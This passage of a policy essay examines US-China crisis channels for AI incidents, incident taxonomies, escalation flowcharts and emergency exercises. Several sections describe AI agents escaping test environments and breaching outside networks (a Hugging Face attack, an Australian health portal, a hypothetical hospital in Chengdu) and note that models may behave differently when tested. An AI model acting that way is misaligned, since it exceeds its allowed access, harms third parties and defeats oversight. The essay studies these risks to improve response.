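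Existing rules were not written for such a channel. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report to Californian authorities wouldn't automatically reach the person in Washington who answers Beijing. China's cybersecurity rules set much shorter deadlines for serious incidents, including one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, but they mainly cover organisations whose own networks are affected, not a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's.

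A company may also not know what its systems have done. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July, according to its technical report. A reporting deadline that starts when the company finds out would not have required a report in the intervening week. Governments could shorten the delay by requiring developers to monitor what their agents send out of a test environment, and by giving them somewhere to report a suspicion before legal review is complete.

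### Three objections to relying on a channel

Leaders might set up a channel instead of limiting what their companies build, and two of Trump's remarks gave critics some reason to worry about this. Before the summit, he said that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the White House announced the channel, he said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", AP reported.

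The Cold War record is somewhat reassuring, because crisis channels were set up alongside arms limits. The 1963 hotline came a few weeks before the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the 1971 agreement came out of the same negotiations that capped missile launchers in 1972. The superpowers may simply have been willing to do several things at once in those years. But a channel displaces limits only if the limits were otherwise achievable, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. If he is right, refusing the channel would not have produced limits either. The objection would become much stronger if officials began to cite the channel as a reason limits were unnecessary.

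A government can also withdraw a channel to punish its rival, as China did with military talks in 2022. The US-China AI dialogue looks vulnerable to this because China has tied it to good relations, so suspending it would be a natural way to show that relations have worsened. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the dialogue as part of a constructive relationship built on respect and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Some Chinese analysts also worry that hotlines may make American forces bolder near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

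The best way to protect the line is probably to make it routine. Refusing a call between ministers makes news, but few people would notice if duty officers stopped exchanging hourly test messages, so stopping them would have little political value. The two governments could agree in writing to keep the line open when they suspend the dialogue, and let junior technical staff send routine notices without political approval. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they pass through it. A first message that gives only addresses and times reveals much less than one that describes how the agent got past its safeguards.

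The third worry is that a rival will use the channel to deceive. In December 1979, Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called this false, since Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them. The lie did little damage because Carter didn't depend on the hotline for his facts. Officials who receive an AI notification should likewise treat it as a claim whose details their own technicians can check. An attacker might still use a false notice to gain a few hours, so the recipient should disconnect the affected machines before discussing intentions.

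### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause major physical or financial damage, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacks its computers. A similar incident has already occurred between allies. In 2026, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

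In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills one afternoon when the agent escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is the middle of the night. While looking for computing power, the agent accidentally crashes the servers that store scans and admissions records.

| Hours after entry | With a working channel | Without one |
|---|---|---|
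| 1 | The hospital switches to paper, diverts ambulances and alerts the authorities | The same |
| 2 | Technicians trace the traffic to a rented American server, and Beijing asks Washington whether it knows the source | Technicians trace the traffic to a rented American server |
| 3 | The company notices strange traffic, stops the agent and calls the government's duty officer | The company notices strange traffic, stops the agent and starts an internal inquiry |
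| 5 | Washington confirms that an American company's agent is probably responsible, and sends the addresses it used | Chinese analysts report a possible American intelligence operation |
| 8 | Engineers on both sides look for copies of the agent and stolen passwords | Officials in Beijing discuss a response in kind |
| 10 | Beijing has an explanation that its own technicians have partly checked | Beijing approves an attack on an American network |
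| 12 | A patient dies in a diverted ambulance, and the leaders speak | A patient dies, and Beijing publicly blames the US |

With the channel, the first useful answer arrives five hours before Beijing would otherwise have decided to retaliate. The company takes three hours to notice the problem, and the government takes two more to check the report and approve a reply. If the company needed a week, as OpenAI did, its warning would come far too late. Beijing's question at hour 2 would then be the most important message, because it could prompt Washington to call every company running such tests. The victim will often know about an intrusion before the developer does, so a right to ask, like the one in Article 5 of the 1971 agreement, may be more useful than a duty to notify.

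The channel could fail at several points in this timetable. Beijing might not ask, if its officials were sure they already knew the answer. The American duty officer might have no list of companies to call. At hour 5, an intelligence agency might object that the addresses reveal too much. Without them, Beijing would again have little reason to believe a statement that it was an accident.

The same incident would be more dangerous if a Chinese company's agent were in an American hospital. Bessent said after Shenzhen that attacks using AI came from Chinese models, which suggests that American officials would start with a low estimate of the chance of an accident. Like the suspicious country that held out at 56%, they would need more evidence in a Chinese notification to change their minds.

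According to Melanie Sisson, another Brookings scholar whom VOA interviewed, word should have reached both leaders quickly if the incident had affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The hospital case is less obvious. At hour 3 the American duty officer knows only that a test agent has sent unexpected traffic to a foreign address. Nobody has died, and the company isn't sure anything is broken. The officer has to decide whether this is serious enough to report to a rival government and will decide faster if the two governments have already agreed on what "serious" means.

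## Shared definitions and severity scales for AI incidents

Whether the American duty officer in the hospital example should call Beijing depends on four kinds of rule, which governments can agree on separately:

- An incident taxonomy is an agreed set of categories for describing AI incidents. It tells the officer what kind of event this is, for example "unauthorised access by an AI agent during testing".
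- A severity scale grades how bad the event is.
- A reporting duty sets out who must tell whom, and by when. It might give the company 24 hours to tell a government office.
- An escalation threshold is the agreed point at which an incident must be passed to a higher authority or to another state.

Countries can agree on a definition, a severity scale or a duty to report without agreeing on the other two. The US and China could both call the crashed hospital servers a "serious incident" and still disagree about whether anyone had to report it. A duty can also exist without a scale, as it did for nuclear accidents between 1986 and 1990. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who sends and receives reports, how the duty is enforced, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens afterwards.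 Of these, a shared taxonomy settles only the type of incident and perhaps how far the risk must have materialised before it counts.

### What the current rules require

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has produced the closest thing to a shared taxonomy. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so yet. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible items of information about an incident to 29.

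Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, country and company are optional, so a valid report could omit the facts that another government would need first. The form also has a single field for organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. If a criminal used a freely downloadable model, that field could make the model's developer look like the attacker. Both problems are easy to fix, since Perset and colleagues expect some users to adapt the form and make more items mandatory. But the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the framework as non-binding, and China is not an OECD member.

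Laws in Europe, the US and China add duties, but with different definitions:

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | None | Whoever adopts the form |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, involving high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
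| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same harms, involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Four types of "critical safety incident", most of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in an emergency |
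| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Damage to networks or data, in four grades | From one hour for critical infrastructure | Regulators and the police |

China does not appear to have an equivalent duty written for developers of AI models. Its severity grades depend on things such as how long a service is down, how many people's data leaks and how much money is lost. These are easier to measure than a "breach of fundamental rights", but they leave out how the AI system behaved.

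The Omnibus, a package of EU amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Published accounts disagree on whether it also postponed Article 73. That article is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, which suggests that its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands. The date may matter little in practice, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and will have little to apply to until the rules for those systems take effect. The Article 55 duty for the most capable models has applied since August 2025.

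These rules differ most clearly when an event has not hurt anyone. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a leading model, the numbers that make up the trained system, and can then run it without its safeguards. The OECD would call this a hazard. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice would report it within five days if they suspected their model had played a part in the breach. In California, it would become reportable as a theft only once it had led to death or injury. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should be reported to other governments immediately unless the company can confirm that it has contained the leak.

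The laws in the table can give the American duty officer better information, but not a reason to call Beijing. None of them requires a company or a government to warn a rival state.

### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

In the nuclear system, an event's severity rating is separate from the duty to notify other states. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. As Gomez and colleagues point out, INES is a tool for informing the public. The duty to notify other states, which dates from 1986, depends on whether radioactive material could cross a border, however severe the accident is at home.

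Fukushima shows why this separation is useful. Japan rated the accident at 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and reached 7 only on 12 April. The French regulator had publicly suggested 6 within days of the accident. A warning that had to wait for the final rating would have come a month late. That rating, the highest on the scale, also put Fukushima level with Chernobyl. People naturally read a 7 as "another Chernobyl", but Japanese officials estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material.

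Health officials use a short questionnaire, the decision instrument of the International Health Regulations, to decide which outbreaks to report internationally. They ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the outbreak is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Countries must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Officials don't need to confirm the cause of an outbreak before they notify the WHO. The same rule would be sensible for AI incidents, because companies may take weeks to work out why an agent misbehaved.

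The WHO then decides whether the event is an international emergency. A country can therefore report an event without claiming that it is an emergency, but this doesn't protect the country from the consequences of reporting. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later called Omicron. Within days, Britain, the US, the EU and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa's report. South Africa's government compared the bans to a punishment for its skill at genetic sequencing.

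A government that discovers an AI incident could face a similar choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting the incident would do the government 10 units of harm through sanctions and embarrassment, and being caught hiding it would do 30. A purely self-interested government reports only if the chance of getting caught is above 10 ÷ 30, or one in three. If its rival promises not to punish prompt reports, and this reduces the harm from reporting to 3, the threshold falls to one in ten. Better detection also encourages reporting, which is another use for the logs and network monitors that engineers are developing for verification.

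The promise may be hard to keep. Under the regulations, states are already supposed to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but governments imposed the Omicron bans anyway, partly because voters expected them to act. Civil aviation has been more successful at encouraging reports. Under its international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. However, airlines and regulators in different countries all want to prevent crashes, whereas a government racing a rival on AI may be glad to see the rival's best company embarrassed.

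### Eight questions for escalating an AI incident

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work with the same taskforce as the capability-planning pilot, used these precedents to make a flowchart for AI incidents. It has three possible results: escalate, which calls for an international response; alert, which shares information or asks for help; and discard.

An assessor first asks whether an AI system helped to cause the incident, and keeps doubtful cases open while investigators look for more evidence. The assessor then asks whether the system is in scope. The flowchart covers all AI systems, including military ones, though Gomez and colleagues accept that defence channels would handle military cases in practice. The EU AI Act, by contrast, excludes purely military systems.

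The third question covers events that are too dangerous for the assessor to wait until harm occurs. The assessor escalates at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it can stop its system. The health regulations' list of always-notifiable diseases works the same way.

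The fourth question is whether the incident belongs to a pattern. Ten minor incidents with one cause may matter more than a single moderate one. The assessor groups incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they happened within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for incidents that share a way of using AI, and about 90 days if different models have developed the same bad behaviour. EU banking rules already have a similar provision, with a six-month window.

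The fifth question is whether the harm is at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale, which leads straight to escalation. If the harm is milder, the assessor asks whether it has occurred in more than one country, or is still spreading in a way that another country must help to stop. The seventh question is whether permanent damage in one country has consequences for others. The last is whether a near miss has revealed a fault that other companies' systems may share. If it has, the result is an alert.

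Assessors judge permanence by estimating D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. They rarely know D on the first day, so they start with the highest value that fits the first report and revise it later. They start high because a government can always stand down but may not be able to make up for a delayed response.

Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents and on invented variations of them. They identified three faults in existing rules. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, but the developer may never see the harm because it happens on other people's computers. Others treat each incident separately, so patterns across incidents are missed. And some use legal terms that nobody can apply quickly, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

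The flowchart also has practical problems. A single company can check for a shared technical cause, but only a central body that sees many companies' reports could spot most of the other patterns, and the US and China share no such body. Public data would be a poor substitute, because more than a third of recent entries in the largest public database of AI incidents name no known developer. Gomez and colleagues examined a Russian disinformation network whose stories chatbots repeated as fact. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the network, which left no trace in any developer's own monitoring. The flowchart's designers also leave open which institution should use it, deferring that question to later work.

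### The Medicare portal under two schemes

The Australian health portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June 2026 belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. How to classify the breach depends mainly on whether the agent copied patients' records and whether OpenAI could stop it. The table compares two hypothetical versions of the event:

| Version | OECD framework | Gomez and colleagues' flowchart |
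|---|---|---|
| The agent copied some records, and OpenAI stopped it | Incident, because it violated patients' privacy | Alert or discard, if the harm stayed below level 4 and within Australia |
| The agent copied nothing, but OpenAI could not confirm that it was able to stop it | Hazard, or serious hazard | Escalate immediately |

The two schemes rank the versions in opposite orders. The OECD's terms depend on whether harm has happened, which suits a database for learning from past mistakes. The flowchart puts more weight on what could happen next. Both are defensible, but an American official using one and an Australian official using the other could agree on every fact and still disagree about which version was worse. California's law probably wouldn't require a report of either, since nobody died or was injured.

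Events in July could also have changed the result. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, at most 42 days after the Medicare access. If the two incidents had a similar cause, a 60-day or 90-day window would count them together. A 30-day window would do so only if the Medicare access came in the second half of June. Together the incidents affected organisations in Australia and the US, and harm in two countries is enough for escalation. An event that looked local in June could therefore have become international in July, although nothing more had happened in Australia.

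The same number can mean different things on different severity scales. Level 3 means "substantial" harm on Gomez and colleagues' scale and a "serious incident" on INES, while the third of the OECD's five grades is "incident". If a warning to a rival gives only a number, the officials who receive it may look it up on the wrong scale.

### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

Governments may agree on all these terms and still not know how close they are to disaster. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in a 2012 experiment about climate change, in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips and could put any number into a common pot. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each group member received 5 cents for every chip in the pot. If the pot fell short of a threshold, everyone lost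 €15.

In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Once everyone else has given 15, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 but loses more than €15, so nobody gains by cheating. Most of these groups reached the threshold. In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. These groups could still discuss targets and make pledges, but they almost always fell short.

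Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who gives the chip, and every chip also pays back 5 cents, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth about €2 to the group as a whole. The failure occurs because each student does better by leaving the giving to others, even though all of them would be better off if everyone gave more.

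The result depends on the width of the range. If the threshold lies in a range of W chips, one more chip is worth 0.05 + 15/W euros to the giver. That is at least €1 only if W is below about 16. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges and found a similarly sharp divide. Researchers may therefore have to reduce the uncertainty a great deal before they see much benefit.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this kind of result to AI developers, who have different beliefs about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how others would respond. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. But in the 2012 experiment, only uncertainty about the location mattered. When the threshold was fixed and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, groups did about as well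 as with full certainty.

The students' results may not apply to governments, since the students were playing for only a few euros. Escalation thresholds also differ from tipping points, because officials can choose when they will call each other but not when an AI system becomes uncontrollable. Precise notification rules would not reveal when that will happen, so they can't solve the problem that the students failed to solve. They can remove a smaller uncertainty, about whether the other side will call, but only if both sides can check the facts that trigger a call. As Mengesha and colleagues note, joint action can fail because parties disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and at present nobody can reliably confirm whether the thresholds that AI companies publish have been crossed.

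### When a rating becomes an accusation

If talks begin, common terms let negotiators start on the rules without first agreeing on vocabulary. They also make warnings less likely to be misunderstood during a race, when translators are rushed and readers are suspicious. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official could read an American notice about a "safety incident" as reporting a security incident, which sounds more like an attack. American and Chinese scientists published a joint glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. An equivalent for AI incidents would cost little and be hard to use against anyone.

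A severity rating is easier to misuse. An American official who wanted to ban a Chinese model could cite its "level 5 incident", and a Chinese official could use the same label to argue that American companies had lost control of their technology. Assuming the worst until more evidence arrives would make such misuse more likely. This approach is sensible for a government planning its own response, but a rival could quote the first, highest rating long after the government had lowered it.

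Nobody is well placed to assign a severity rating to an AI incident. In the nuclear system, the country where the event happens rates it and has a reason to choose a low number, while the victim of an AI incident would have a reason to choose a high one. A neutral body would be better, but the US and China would first have to agree on one, which is unlikely while they are racing each other to develop AI.

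A first notice to a rival could therefore leave out the rating and keep to facts, including whether the developer had confirmed that it could stop the system. The trigger for sending it could also be factual, such as the unauthorised access that Triolo suggests. Each government could still grade the incident privately to decide how many people to alert. Leaving out the rating does lose some information, and an official who receives twenty notices a week will want to know which to read first. Marking a notice "urgent" when the recipient needs to act within hours would help, and the sender would not have to rate the harm or assign blame.

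The OECD says that a standardised framework "will foster global cooperation" on AI risks, but agreement about what has gone wrong doesn't guarantee a response. An article in Just Security argues that the global response failed when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images, including images of children. The article calls this an easy case because child sexual abuse material isn't protected expression anywhere. Critics may therefore think that work on definitions addresses the wrong problem. Their objection is strong against proposals that offer a taxonomy in place of a duty or a communication channel. It is weaker against a taxonomy that officials will use on a channel that already exists, or that the US and China have at least agreed to set up.

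The two governments could easily find out how much their classifications differ by each classifying the same twenty past incidents independently and then comparing results. The Medicare case would be a good first one because the company was American and the victim Australian, so neither government would be accusing the other. Any disagreement over whether it was a hazard, an incident or a reason to call the other government would then come up in a meeting rather than during a crisis.

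## Briefed officials, assigned responsibilities and rehearsals

A duty officer can act on shared definitions only if the officer has legal authority, a written plan and some understanding of the technology, and knows the people who will answer the phone in the rival government. An official can easily have one of these without the others. In the example of the hospital in Chengdu, an American officer might know that an escaped agent could copy itself to other servers but have no power to make a cloud company disconnect them, or have the power but not know which company to call.

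Some of these assets also last longer than others:

| Asset | When the official leaves | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Leaves too, unless someone briefs the successor | Senior appointees start again, while career staff remember |
| Legal authority | Stays with the post | Stays until someone repeals it, but may go unused |
| Written plan | Stays in the files | The new government may ignore it |
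| Acquaintance abroad | Mostly leaves too | Survives among diplomats, retired officials and academics |

On 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump's first inauguration, outgoing American officials took their successors through a pandemic exercise. By March 2020, Politico reported, about two-thirds of the incoming officials who attended had left the government. The Obama administration had also written a 69-page pandemic playbook, which the Trump administration reportedly set aside. The legal powers remained, including the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private factories. Trump invoked it in March 2020.

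A government that wants its preparations to last should brief career staff as well as ministers, and repeat the briefing whenever someone takes over a relevant post. This takes few resources, whether the next shock leads to a race or to talks.

### Proposals for AI emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to plan for AI as governments plan for terrorism or pandemics. It uses scenarios about loss of control, the theft of a powerful model and biological weapons to examine how the US government would detect and respond to each. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new AI system to do its research ten times faster. Some employees fear the system threatens national security, but they don't know whom in government to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously.

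Several of their recommendations address this problem. Officials would interview employees at AI companies regularly, experts would staff a hotline, and government auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's security advisers. The government would also decide which agency handles what, write plans with specific triggers, and hold regular drills.

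A new unit can still lose most of its staff within a few years, even if it was created by law. Wasil and colleagues cite the White House's pandemic office as an example of existing preparedness. Congress created the office by law in 2022, but by mid-2025, after the change of government, press reports said that it had almost no staff.

Once someone has noticed a threat, the warning has to reach people with authority. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests borrowing from CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. Routing every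 message through one agency can stop false alarms, but it can also block a real warning.

Her government-run AI project would include a verification team and a geopolitics division. The division would write plans for three diplomatic crises: a rival's breakthrough, a threat of military action, and the discovery that the project's own risks are unacceptable. A team that had to write all three plans would be less likely to treat competition as the only possibility.

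*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response to a loss of control. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently during tests. The study recommends shared detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers practise, and ready-to-use containment measures. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so money for earlier detection may do more good than a more detailed shutdown plan.

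Officials may also hesitate to order a shutdown if they don't know how much harm it would do. Backup supplies of power, food and medicine would make the decision easier, and would be just as useful after a rival's cyberattack.

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published on 25 September 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, examines Britain's readiness for AI security incidents, including disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. Legal authority is a difficulty in responding to such incidents. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, but these expire after 30 days, and the government didn't use the power even during COVID-19. Ministers would lose hours if their lawyers had to work out during an attack whether the Act allowed them to give orders to an AI company.

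Governments have since adopted parts of this agenda. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told American agencies to add AI to existing procedures for cyber incidents. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. These steps mostly fit AI into existing arrangements, and outsiders can't easily tell how many officials have practised using them.

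### The Scenario Response Registry

Good plans can conflict if the organisations that wrote them never compare them. Suppose a cloud company plans to shut down a whole region of its data centres if an AI agent copies itself there. A hospital network plans to move its records to the cloud if its own servers fail, and its backup is in that region. If an agent attacks both organisations on the same day, the cloud company's shutdown would make the hospital network's backup unavailable when it is needed.

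Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to catch such conflicts. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for these scenarios, listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and clashes, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The library could be widely accessible while the plans stayed confidential.

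Companies have reasons to stay vague. A precise trigger limits their freedom to keep a profitable product running, and keeping a plan up to date takes staff and data. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. Suppose that taking a model offline for a week would cost a company $50 million, and that the authority has only an even chance of proving that the trigger was met. The bond would have to exceed $100 million for taking the model offline to be less expensive, on average, than leaving it running. A company could also choose a trigger that it never expected to meet, so the panel would have to judge the triggers as well as the promises.

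An if-then plan can also allow a company to weaken its safeguards to keep up with a rival. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. A registry would at least let officials see in advance how many companies intended to respond to a reckless rival by relaxing their own precautions.

The registry would be useful within the US even during a race with China, because an American authority doesn't need China's consent to compare American plans. If the two countries were in talks, they could exchange the few entries that concern each other, such as a promise to ask about an unexplained intrusion before retaliating. Exchanging everything would be unwise, because a rival could learn from a list of triggers how far it can go without provoking a response.

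### Two pandemic rehearsals

Rehearsals can reveal such problems before a crisis, but somebody then has to fix them. In October 2016, about 950 people from British ministries, local authorities, hospitals, prisons and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report found that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a pandemic's extreme demands, and listed 22 lessons. Work on only eight of them was complete when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Many of the staff had been moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

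The follow-up work had produced a draft emergency bill, however, which officials used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Cygnus also used the influenza plan's assumptions. In Exercise Alice, a smaller rehearsal earlier in 2016 that used a coronavirus, participants did raise quarantine and contact tracing, so the choice of scenario affected what officials learned.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. It simulated an influenza virus from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and an inability to replace medical supplies quickly. In March 2020, in the middle of the COVID-19 response, the administration moved the lead from the health department to the emergency management agency.

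Britain had time to act on its findings and the US had only a few months, so Britain's failure is harder to excuse. The exercises may still have helped, since nobody knows how the responses would have gone without them. But a list of lessons does little good unless each one has a named owner, a budget and a deadline. Because AI systems change within months, a government could schedule a second, shorter exercise half a year later to test only the problems found in the first.

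### Whether players raced or negotiated

RAND has run a series of AI exercises in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and are spreading around the world.

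The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because it would be hard to mobilise forces against China while asking for its help.

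After learning that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs called cooperation with China vital and wished a back channel had been set up beforehand. But in every run, some players also wanted plans to develop AI quickly for cyberdefence. Players identified a few steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

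These results come from a small and unusual group. According to the report, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and the third run had one current or former official among its 12 players. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the players could recommend cooperation without finding out whether China would agree. They also knew for certain who the culprit was, which real officials might not know for months.

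Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise whose scenario is closer to a capability leap than an attack. The players first hear that China has launched a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have reached that level and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

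In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, and the companies generally end up racing each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader. This is weaker evidence of what governments would do than it seems, because the game's designers set out to study race-like conditions.

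*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had backed and funded. This gave the officials a conflict of interest, because acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks, and without agreed thresholds they spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. They wanted international cooperation but found negotiation too slow, which is an argument for settling at least the procedures beforehand.

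### What officials hear in a briefing

Better information could prevent a panicked response. In Robot Insurgency, players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. An official who already knew how investigators trace an AI agent, and how long tracing takes, might be more willing to wait for the result.

A briefing about a rival's strength could do the opposite. In July 2026, American lawmakers took part in a wargame in which Chinese hackers disrupted ports, railways and airports. ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* reports that the lawmakers were also briefed on the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and told that China's cyber capabilities were three to five months behind America's. An Army exercise with 14 technology companies, covered by Breaking Defense, likewise assumed that an adversary was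 using AI to attack American networks. Such exercises are reasonable preparation for war, but they give players little practice in asking the adversary for help.

An accurate briefing may come too late to reverse a military build-up that inaccurate warnings helped to start. In the late 1950s, American leaders heard warnings of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which added to the pressure to build more missiles. By September 1961, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the US still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

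Warnings about danger don't reliably lead to talks either. In October 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the US had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. He later pursued both an arms build-up and arms control.

The content of a briefing probably matters, but it doesn't alone determine how people respond. In Robot Insurgency, the same people favoured cooperation much more clearly once they learned that no government was responsible. In Two Moonshots, people who had heard the same scenario responded differently depending on which danger they already took more seriously. Similarly, one lawmaker could see a lead of three to five months as something to protect, while another could see it as too short to make America safe without China's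 cooperation.

RAND could test this by assigning briefings at random. Before playing the same scenario, half the groups would hear mainly about the dangers of AI and half about China's progress, and observers would score their recommendations for racing and for talks separately. The test would need a fair number of groups. If eight of ten groups in one half recommended new restrictions on China and four of ten did in the other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. With the same proportions and 20 groups in each half, it would occur about one time in 45. Running 40 sessions is feasible, because RAND has already run 20 across Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and a biological scenario reported in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

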